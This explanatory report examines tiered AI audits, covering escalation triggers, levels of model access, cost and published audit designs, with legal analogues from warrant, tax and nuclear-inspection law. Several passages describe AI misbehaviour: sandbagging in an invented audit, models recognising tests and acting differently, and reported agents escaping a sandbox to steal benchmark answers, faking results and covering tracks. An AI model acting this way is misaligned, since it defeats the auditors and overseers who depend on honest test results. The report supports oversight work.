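# Tiered AI audits: when routine checks should lead to deeper access

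## What a tiered audit is and why anyone would want one

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, and usually of the company behind it, by people who do not work for that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the most capable models and defines them as outside checks on developers' safety and security claims, made with deep and secure access to non-public information. In a tiered audit scheme, every model or developer goes through a routine tier, a set of tests that the auditor fixed in advance. Some go on to a deep tier, a wider and more exploratory examination, usually with access to the model's internals and interviews with staff.

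Escalation is the move from the routine tier to the deep tier. A trigger is the result, event or suspicion that permits or requires escalation, and the authorizer is the person or body whose decision opens the deep tier. Medical screening works the same way, with everyone getting a cheap test and only a few people going on to a biopsy.

The developer is the company that trains the model and keeps it on its servers. The auditor is the outside assessor, which in 2026 is mostly one of a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The regulator is a public body that can set the rules, receive the report or act as authorizer. In the United States, nobody fully fills this role yet. The document that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026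 contains voluntary steps, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes two laws that California's governor signed that month, one on standards for the organisations that employ auditors and one creating a registry of them.

### An imagined audit

The following case is invented, numbers included. A developer plans to release a new model in six weeks. An auditor gets access through an API, which lets outside programs send text to a model and receive its replies. The auditor runs the tests it filed with the regulator beforehand: 200 hacking exercises, a set of biology questions, and some staged scenes in which a model could gain by deceiving its operator. The new model beats its predecessor in nearly every area, but it solves 31 percent of the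 hacking exercises, compared with 44 percent for the older model. In a dozen transcripts, its written reasoning includes a remark that the exercise looks artificial.

The developer's safety training may have made the model worse at hacking, the test software may have had a fault, or the model may have been able to do the exercises but held back, which researchers call sandbagging. The model's replies alone won't show which happened, because a model that can't solve an exercise can give the same wrong answer as one that won't.

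The scheme's rules list an unexplained fall of more than ten points in a model's score on a dangerous skill as a trigger, so the auditor writes to the authorizer, a panel appointed by the regulator. The auditor asks to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on examples the auditor chooses), read its internal activity, see the records of its last months of training and interview two engineers. The developer objects that the release date is close and that the training records contain its most valuable trade secrets. The panel grants the requests but limits the records to the weeks in which the score fell, and gives the auditor thirty days.

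The deep examination takes place in a locked room at the developer's office. The auditors use company machines that log every command, and the model never leaves the servers. After brief fine-tuning on a few dozen solved exercises, the model's score rises to 58 percent. It probably had most of the skill already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it that much. In an interview, an engineer says that a late stage of training had penalised the model for solving anything that resembled a hacking drill. The auditor sends a full report to the regulator and the developer's board, and publishes a shorter one stating which tests it ran, what access it had and what the panel withheld. The developer postpones the release to strengthen its safeguards.

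Suppose instead that the fine-tuned model had stayed at 31 percent and nothing else had turned up. The drop would then have been a harmless side effect of training and the trigger a false alarm, and the developer would have lost a month and opened its records for little benefit. Now suppose the model had held back less and scored 43 percent. This would have been a miss, meaning a real problem that doesn't set off the trigger, and nobody reading the routine report would have known about it.

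### What each kind of access allows

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added a category for everything that surrounds the model. Three other terms come up often. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the values that arise inside the network as it processes a particular input. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly.

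| Access | What the auditor can reach | An example of what the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Set the model hundreds of hacking exercises and count the solutions |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal signals, such as output probabilities or some activations | Read off the probability that the model gave to the right answer, where a black-box tester must estimate it from many repeated tries |
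| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Train the model briefly on a dangerous task to find out whether it has a skill that it does not show |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs and staff | Trace a bad habit of the model to a dataset or to a decision that somebody made |

Outside-the-box access is a separate dimension from white-box access, not a level above it. An auditor could read all of a company's documents without ever prompting the model, or study the weights for months without learning how the training went. In the imagined audit, fine-tuning showed that the model had the skill, but the auditors needed an interview to find out why its score had dropped.

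Casper and colleagues also describe intermediate, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This is an obvious compromise for a developer afraid of theft.

The labels are less settled than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and allows changes to the mathematical objective of that training only at the white-box level. Its black-box level can include the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Two contracts for grey-box access may therefore give auditors quite different access.

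### Why deep access does not go to everyone

Cost is the easiest obstacle to quantify. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which lasts from a few weeks to a few months and relies mostly on querying the model, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They estimate that an audit at the next level, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews over several months, would cost $1 million or more. Continuous audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates with "very high uncertainty", so the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude.

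Even so, they allow a rough estimate of when tiers save money. Suppose a routine audit costs R, a deep one costs D, and a share p of routine audits escalate. A tiered scheme then costs R + pD per model, against D if every model goes straight to a deep audit, so tiers are cheaper as long as p is below 1 − R/D. With D at $1 million and R between $300,000 and $600,000, the break-even share lies between 70 and 40 percent. Tiers therefore save a good deal if one audit in ten escalates, but may save nothing if half do. If D is higher, as it probably is for white-box work, the case for tiers gets stronger.

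Developers worry more about leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that even output probabilities can let a determined evaluator work out details of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct internal parameters, perhaps even weights. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An auditor with several clients may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that remote evaluations are vulnerable to hackers, including state-backed ones. They would prefer to have evaluators on site but consider that infeasible for now. Still, Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, and expect that technical and legal safeguards can address most of the risk.

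Few experts can examine a frontier model in depth, and Brundage and colleagues note that many of them own shares in the companies that need auditing. Independence rules shrink the pool further. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, calls for barring evaluation organisations that have other significant business with frontier AI companies. Deep audits also take up the time of the developer's staff, who must set up the safeguards and answer questions, often just before a release.

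### Why fixed tests alone are not enough

Deep audits are expensive, but a regulator that relied only on routine tests could miss serious flaws, because a fixed test covers very little. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden phrases that switch on bad behaviour) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Evaluators may also have too little time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had about a week.

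Another weakness is specific to AI, because a language model can often tell that it is being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define narrowly in *EvalDetectBench* as the capability to distinguish tests from real use. They asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that the model rates every test transcript as more likely to be a test than any real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These scores measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, but Li and colleagues deliberately did not study how often models consider the question unprompted.

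The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they notice a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions more often once researchers had removed its reasoning about being in a test. But Knecht and colleagues (2026), reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. A model that spots a test may behave well to pass it, so that auditors miss a problem. It may also behave badly because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, as Li and colleagues warn, which produces a false alarm. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because the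 model mentioned being tested too often.

Apollo Research, writing with the auditing institute AVERI, reaches a conclusion that weakens the case for tiers. It argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It concludes that they should have, at minimum, access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and access to activations by default wherever someone can reasonably suspect sandbagging. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would receive the access it recommends, but the argument does not depend on that. If a model can shape the result that is supposed to trigger deeper access, the trigger is weakest in the cases that matter most. A defender of tiers can reply that the routine tier need not be shallow, and that "reasonable suspicion of sandbagging" is itself a trigger, though a very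 sensitive one. The disagreement is then about how much access the routine tier includes and how little it takes to move beyond it.

### Four design questions

A test score, an accident or a tip from an employee could trigger escalation. A more sensitive trigger misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI has no agreed measure even of how much a model must change to prompt a new review.

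*Who authorizes it?* At present it is mostly the developer, since nobody else holds the model. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside assessors, each on different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's terms let OpenAI withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds and choose which staff the assessors may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

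*What safeguards apply?* The imagined audit used a locked room and logged machines, and the weights were not moved. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, non-disclosure agreements and access limited to what each evaluator's role requires. Developers will resist escalation if safeguards are weak, but very tight safeguards may mean the deep tier reveals little more than the routine one.

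Some deep audits could be chosen at random, with no trigger. Because a random audit doesn't depend on what the routine tests caught, it can find problems they missed. Deep access without a trigger already exists, but by agreement rather than random selection. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

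The evidence on these questions comes from published audit designs and legal texts, statistics and game theory, experiments on models, the records of arms inspectors and domestic regulators, and the AI investigations of 2026. As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet run a complete tiered regime on an AI developer, with routine tests, a trigger, an authorizer and a deep tier. OpenAI said in November 2026 that no standards exist yet even for assessors who work inside a company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

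## Published designs for AI audits with more than one level

Several groups have published designs for audits with more than one level, or for investigations that begin where an ordinary audit stops. The designs differ most in what triggers a deeper examination. Some base this on the stakes, so a company near the frontier or a model with a large jump in ability gets a deep examination regardless of test results. Others allow one only after a finding, such as an anomaly or an accident.

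Whether the stakes or a finding opens the deeper level affects both the cost of auditing and the chance of missing a dangerous model. If the stakes set the level, a model can't avoid close examination by doing badly on a test, but harmless frontier models cost as much to audit as dangerous ones. If a finding opens the deeper level, most models need only the routine tier, but the audit can miss a dangerous model that doesn't set off the trigger. In the imagined audit, the trigger was a finding, the fall in a test score.

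### Levels set by the stakes

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level indicates how much confidence its conclusions deserve, and each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level and duration | What the auditor can reach | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with chains of thought and output scores; some documents; a few key staff | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Skills that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
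| AAL-2: months at least | Grey-box access with all safeguards removable; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Sloppy safety work; favourable test results that the company picked out | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools; collusion; tampered hardware |
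| AAL-4: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take its statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves, for instance by rerunning a sample of the company's tests, but they still assume that the sample is typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they no longer assume that the company is honest, but they do assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, adversarial testers also attack the monitoring.

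Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this group might include, for example, any company that within the past year built a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Beyond that, they deliberately don't specify which companies need which level, though they say that greater public concern and stronger incentives to cut corners are reasons to go higher. They recommend that access be proportional to the level sought and to the perceived risk of the company's systems before the audit.

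This scheme wouldn't have needed a trigger in the imagined audit. A frontier developer would have been at AAL-2 from the start, and AAL-2 auditors routinely look for sandbagging, with access to model internals. They would have had a fair chance of catching the model even if it had scored 43 percent and triggered no further checks. But the scheme requires every frontier developer to pay for an AAL-2 audit.

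In this scheme, events mostly affect the timing of reviews. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident could prompt an extra review of whether the company had its controls in place and made sound decisions about risk. Software would continuously monitor things that change daily, such as the behaviour of an API, and raise an alert when a system departs from the parameters that the auditors certified. Each certificate would list the model version and safety settings it is based on, and a material change would flag or downgrade it until auditors had reviewed the system again. Whether an event also widens access depends on the contract between auditor and company, which Brundage and colleagues say should define when access may expand, shrink or end.

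Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe how much access to the model, information about it and time an evaluator receives. The AALs instead describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | When it might suit | What the evaluator gets | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Black-box access, including chains of thought and versions without safeguards; basic information | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
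| AL2 | A significant jump in capabilities | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities and a detailed account of the company's test methods | 20 business days or more | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | A step-change in capabilities, a release decision that depends on the results, or tools that make white-box access safe | Also activations, gradients, custom training objectives, a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

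The last column refers to the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code has three standards for appropriate access. Best practice means the techniques that model providers accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "more innovative" techniques go beyond it.

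Charnock and colleagues justify the match partly on legal grounds and partly by surveying what companies already do. The Code requires signatories to give outside researchers who monitor a released model access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues reason that evaluators should get the same access before release because the security risk is similar, so they put both in AL1. AL2 covers forms of access that some company had already granted to someone, such as custom fine-tuning and output probabilities. They place white-box access in AL3 because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model.

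This makes the levels depend heavily on custom. The Code's three standards rank methods by how advanced they are, which gives little guidance on when a model is dangerous enough to need them. The link to capability jumps comes from Charnock and colleagues, who suggest it cautiously ("might be suitable"). They leave the choice to the company, which need not offer the same level for every model or every kind of access. They list when evaluators need deeper access as a question for future work. They also warn that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it. The AI Act, the law behind the Code, has separate articles on when officials may demand more.

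Capability jumps are also a weak criterion because someone, usually the developer, has to measure the jump before the evaluator arrives, and a model that holds back in the developer's tests shows no jump. The imagined model scored below its predecessor on hacking, so a developer worried about hacking could have treated it as a minor update and offered AL1, which lacks the fine-tuning that exposed the hidden skill. In this case, setting the access level by the stakes fails much as a badly chosen trigger would, because people judge the stakes partly from test results.

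### Reviews that start from a finding

A company can also open a deeper review of itself. Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into audits of models, of the technical systems around models, and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence but go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longer, but can miss a technical failure. The paper's example is Equifax, the credit bureau that attackers breached in 2017, which had written risk registers and incident policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

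The audit staff can be employees, outside contractors or both. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, partly because the most sensitive material can then stay with employees. The board approves a plan, usually for the coming year, for which areas the auditors will examine and how often. Auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year.

Gomez and colleagues would open an ad hoc review, outside the plan, after a safety incident, an anomaly in a model's behaviour or a breakdown in governance. Their examples include a newly discovered class of jailbreak, odd gaps in monitoring logs, and a release that went ahead without the required safety sign-offs. Such a review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. It is therefore faster and narrower than a scheduled audit, whereas the deep tier in the imagined audit was slower and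 wider than the routine one. This suits a company that needs an answer quickly, but it is less useful to an outsider who suspects that the company has missed or hidden something, because everyone who opens the review or reads its findings works for the company or sits on its board.

METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July 2026, comes closer to a deep tier that involves outsiders. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Earlier that month, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a benchmark. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log every incident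 in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The log would be long, since METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents, including faked results and attempts to cover tracks.

In an investigation, researchers would first ask which models took part and under what safeguards, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with copies of itself, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would remove its cause.

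The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves to answer such questions, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data to count similar incidents. The most thorough version would add ablation tests, in which the company removes part of the training data so that researchers can measure its effect. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It suggests narrower first inquiries that could give the public the basic facts sooner, which would in effect create smaller tiers within the deep one. According to METR's summary, the post also covers how investigators should share their findings.

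Under this proposal, the companies keep the log and put forward the worst cases, so they largely control what triggers deeper access. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell short of the July proposal. METR (2026) concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remediation, both of which were central to the proposal.

One argument for such investigations is that a bad action alone proves little, since the model may have acted for harmless reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument for "model forensics", the study of why a model did something alarming. According to the post, researchers who have examined worrying behaviour closely have mostly found benign explanations. If that pattern holds, many escalations will turn out to be false alarms, and an auditor who stopped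 at the alarming result would often draw the wrong conclusion about the model. A deep tier is therefore useful even when it clears the developer.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes how an investigation should proceed when its access is limited. It uses the access labels differently from most auditors. In the paper, an investigator with grey-box access has the deployed system's logs, prompts and records but cannot see inside the model.

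They illustrate their method with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has only its own logs and stored documents, so it can rule out some explanations and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator sees little beyond the assistant's outputs. It can show that the harm was systematic but not where it came from, and by then the provider has already updated the model.

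In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's workflow, investigators first establish what they can access, then collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, and finally report each claim with a level of confidence that fits their access. When the evidence isn't enough, they ask the provider to disclose more or record the gap in the report. This is escalation by finding, but without an authorizer. The provider can refuse, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that no standard procedure exists for such requests. They call their workflow a first scaffold and say that nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

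Their ranking of evidence by how quickly it disappears matters for any tiered scheme. Activations and other working memory may last no longer than a single request. Logs exist only if someone turned logging on. Weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer holds them. If a panel takes three weeks to authorize a deep audit, the weights may still be intact, but the record of what the model was doing may be gone. A trigger should therefore require the developer to preserve its logs immediately, before anyone decides whether to go further.

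### Inspections at short notice

AAL-4 is designed to work even when the inspected party wants to cheat, as an AI treaty would require. Brundage and colleagues describe it as "treaty-grade" and suggest that it could one day verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety and security standards. Several independently selected audit teams with no shared dependencies would have full access to the organisation. They would visit facilities and interview staff at short notice, and would destructively test samples of hardware for tampering. Governments would probably need to be involved, both for legitimacy and enforcement and because some of the information would be secret.

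These inspections resemble random deep audits more than challenge inspections, in which one state demands to inspect another because it suspects a breach. Brundage and colleagues want the unannounced visits to be regular, so an inspector needs no evidence to make one. Suspicions would come instead from whistleblowers, who would be rewarded for reporting unaccounted computing power or theft. The design leaves out who would rule on a tip, and how a state could object to a visit if it thought the inspectors were really after its secrets. An agreement between rivals would have to settle both questions.

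Both ladders of access, the AALs and AL1 to AL3, thus set the level mainly by the stakes. The schemes triggered by a finding are mostly ways of investigating an accident or anomaly that has already come to light. This is a small set of designs, but none of them contains the central mechanism of a tiered audit, a rule written beforehand that opens deeper access based on the result of a fixed test. Gomez and colleagues come closest. They list crossing a preset evaluation threshold among the reasons to audit an area two or four times a year instead of once, but this makes audits more frequent without deepening access.

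### Whether auditors should need permission to look further

One reason for the gap may be that many auditors dislike the idea of having to meet a condition before they get deeper access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of an audit as it proceeds, because important issues may appear only once the work has begun. They warn that a narrow scope lets a company formally meet its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined. An auditor who must file a request to pursue something odd may decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

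They also describe a problem that tuning the triggers would not solve. A company runs many systems at once, including test versions, internal research models and custom versions for particular customers, so an audit's accurate findings about one system can be wrong for the company as a whole. The public product may be well controlled while an internal tool with much broader permissions is not. A trigger based on the public product's test scores would not fire, because the fault is in a system that nobody tested. AAL-3 largely avoids this problem because everything the company does is in scope from the first day.

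A defender of gates can reply that auditors need permission only for new access, not to follow a lead. Auditors with grey-box access can abandon their plan and spend a week on one strange transcript without asking anyone, but they need authorization to see something new, such as the training records. Brundage and colleagues accept a version of this. They want contracts to state when access may expand, and independent mediation to settle disputes quickly enough not to delay the audit. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they think the auditor should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. Their arrangement also has a gate, but it requires the company to justify refusing access, whereas a formal trigger requires the auditor to justify expanding it.

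Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results, so that they can't fit the criteria to the findings. They also want unstructured probing, because it turns up failures that nobody thought to test for. A tiered audit can keep the two apart, with registered tests that give results readers can compare across companies and a deep tier that is openly exploratory.

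The reply works only if authorization is quick and gives evaluators more time as well as more access. Charnock and colleagues observe that extra information is worth little to evaluators on a short schedule, who are unlikely to be able to review it. Handing over months of training records five days before a release would formally escalate the audit without making it deeper in practice.

In a short audit at AAL-1 or AL1, a formal gate to deeper access would probably give auditors more than they have now, because the developer can usually refuse without explaining why. In a multi-year engagement at AAL-3, where auditors may already examine anything, a gate would only slow them down. Neither a gate nor the current practice helps a short audit find a dangerous system outside its scope. That requires triggers for deeper access that don't depend on the routine tests, such as a tip from an employee,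 a discrepancy in the company's computing records, or random selection.

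## Legal rules on when an inspector may go deeper and who decides

Published AI audit designs lack a written rule for when to go deeper, but other kinds of inspection have had such rules for decades. Housing inspectors, tax examiners and weapons inspectors do much of their work without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, but they need further justification to enter a locked building or read certain confidential records. Their rules differ on how much evidence the inspector needs, who weighs it, and what happens if nobody decides. Of the laws discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act deals with AI.

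### Specific evidence or a neutral plan

In November 1963, a housing inspector came to a San Francisco apartment building for its annual check and heard that a tenant named Camara was living in ground-floor rooms, in violation of the building's permit. Camara refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had a constitutional right to insist on a warrant.

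The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause". In a criminal investigation, this means good reason to believe that a particular place contains what the police are looking for. Camara argued that inspectors should likewise have to show that his own home probably broke the housing code. The Court disagreed, because inspections are meant to make every building safe, and some dangers, such as faulty wiring, cannot be seen from outside and may be unknown even to the occupant. It held that a judge may issue a warrant if reasonable standards for inspecting an area apply to the dwelling. These standards can depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

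The city objected that a judge who couldn't question the choice of area would approve inspections automatically. The Court replied that a tenant at the door can't know whether the code requires an inspection of his home, how far the inspector may look, or whether the inspector has proper authority. A judge can check all three without reconsidering the city's policy.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to workplaces. The owner of Barlow's, an Idaho business, had turned away an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). By five votes to three, the Court held that OSHA needs a warrant when an owner refuses entry. It also held that OSHA can get one either by offering specific evidence of a violation or by showing that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the distribution of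 workers across industries and the desired frequency of inspections. The Court noted that OSHA's application mentioned an inspection programme but did not describe it or explain why Barlow's fell within it.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that issuing warrants without specific cause made them meaningless. The framers of the Fourth Amendment had required specific cause because they feared general warrants, which let officials search wherever they liked. A warrant without specific cause seemed to him closer to that abuse than to a protection against it. He would have allowed routine inspections without a warrant because he considered them reasonable in themselves.

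The two sides also disagreed about whether requiring a warrant would make inspections less of a surprise, since an owner can fix or hide small faults while the inspector gets one. The majority answered that most owners consent, and that an inspector can get a warrant without telling the business and then return unannounced. Stevens expected more owners to refuse once they had the right to. The majority conceded that this might happen and said it would have to wait for evidence.

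Both ways of getting a warrant suit AI audits. A random deep audit is about as neutral as a plan can be. A trigger written in advance falls between a neutral plan and specific evidence. The ten-point rule in the imagined audit applied to every developer, but it picked out one model because of that model's results. A regulator that publishes such a rule before testing begins has a good answer to a company that complains of being singled out.

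A US agency that wanted to examine a model's weights against the developer's wishes would probably need a warrant or a similar court order. The Supreme Court exempts industries with a long tradition of close government supervision, such as liquor and firearms, from the warrant requirement because anyone who enters them knows what to expect. The AI industry has no such tradition. A private auditor working under contract has the developer's consent and doesn't need a warrant, though the contract can let the developer withdraw that consent.

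### Thresholds in tax law

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, can examine a tax return without suspecting anything, but it needs a reason to use some methods, such as estimating people's income from what they own and spend instead of from their records. Section 7602(e) of the tax code, as printed in the U.S. Code (2012), bars the IRS from using "financial status or economic reality" techniques to find unreported income unless it has a "reasonable indication that there is a likelihood" of such income. Congress added this limit in 1998, according to an IRS memorandum.

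Under another IRS memorandum, the IRS has the reasonable indication it needs if a person has filed no tax return and information returns, the forms on which employers and banks report what they have paid someone, show more than $100,000 of income in a year. This evidence comes from third parties, so the taxpayer can't suppress it through answers to the examiner's questions. For an AI developer, a cloud provider's records of computing use could serve the same purpose, because a model can't change them by behaving well in a test.

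This is closer to a tiered audit than the search-warrant cases are, because anyone may be examined and the threshold applies only to a particular intrusive method. An equivalent AI rule would let auditors fine-tune a model if they had a reasonable indication that it had skills its scores didn't show. In the imagined audit, the fall in the hacking score and the model's remarks would easily have met this standard, but a one-point fall with no remarks would not have.

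Churches get much stronger protection. Under section 7611 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code, the IRS may question a church about its tax status only if a high-level Treasury official reasonably believes, on facts recorded in writing, that the church may not qualify for exemption or may owe tax. The IRS must tell the church its concerns, then wait at least 15 days before announcing an examination of church records and at least 15 more before starting it. It must also offer the church a meeting before the examination begins.

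Once an examination has properly begun, the IRS may look at records that its notice didn't list if it needs them to settle the tax question. Examiners can therefore follow a lead without going back to whoever authorized the examination, the freedom that Brundage and colleagues want for AI auditors. But the IRS must normally finish within two years. If it finds nothing that requires a change, it can't raise the same or similar issues for five years without written approval from a more senior official.

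A 1998 reorganisation abolished the IRS's regional commissioners, the senior officials who had approved church inquiries, and Congress did not update the definition of who could approve them. The IRS later let a lower-ranking director approve inquiries. In January 2009, in *United States of America v. Living Word Christian Center*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to enforce a demand for a church's records because this director was four levels below the head of the IRS, whereas a regional commissioner had been one level below. The government argued that she knew more about tax-exempt organisations than a regional commissioner would have. The court replied that the decision required balancing religious freedom against tax enforcement, which called for political accountability more than technical expertise.

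The IRS then stopped auditing churches until it could settle who had the authority to approve audits, according to Christianity Today. In *Letter to DOJ Confirms IRS Intent to Resume Church Tax Inquiries*, the law firm Caplin & Drysdale later interpreted a letter to the Justice Department as a sign that inquiries would resume. The IRS staff manual's *Church Tax Inquiries and Examinations Under IRC 7611* (2023) now assigns the decision to the commissioner of the division for tax-exempt organisations, and repeat inquiries within five years to a deputy commissioner of the whole IRS. An AI law that names an authorizer should therefore also specify who takes over if that office disappears.

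Under section 7612 of the U.S. tax code, the IRS can demand the source code of commercial tax software only if it can't otherwise reasonably check an item on a return, identifies the portion of code it needs, and finds that its need outweighs the risk of exposing trade secrets. It must also give the owner, in advance, a written list of everyone who will see the software. The first two conditions count as met if the IRS has formally asked for the working program and its data, can't check the item without them, and receives nothing for 180 days. Refusing the shallower request therefore makes the deeper one easier. A similar rule for AI could let an auditor ask for white-box access if a developer has withheld grey-box access for some fixed period, though 180 days would be far too long before a release.

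### Who has to collect the votes

States can't easily be forced to let inspectors in, so treaty drafters have paid close attention to who may demand an inspection and who may stop one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, under agreements modeled on its *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Routine inspections under these agreements are fairly predictable. United States rules limit the IAEA's visits mostly to agreed "strategic points" and records, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes notice periods of at least 24 hours or a week for some inspections and concludes that they come as little surprise.

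Under paragraph 73 of the model agreement, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for its task. This threshold is low because the agency doesn't have to accuse anyone of a breach. But paragraph 77 requires it to consult the state and to get the state's agreement before it sees additional places or information. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to arbitration, and the Board can demand urgent action. The state can therefore delay access, as North Korea did in 1993 by refusing it.

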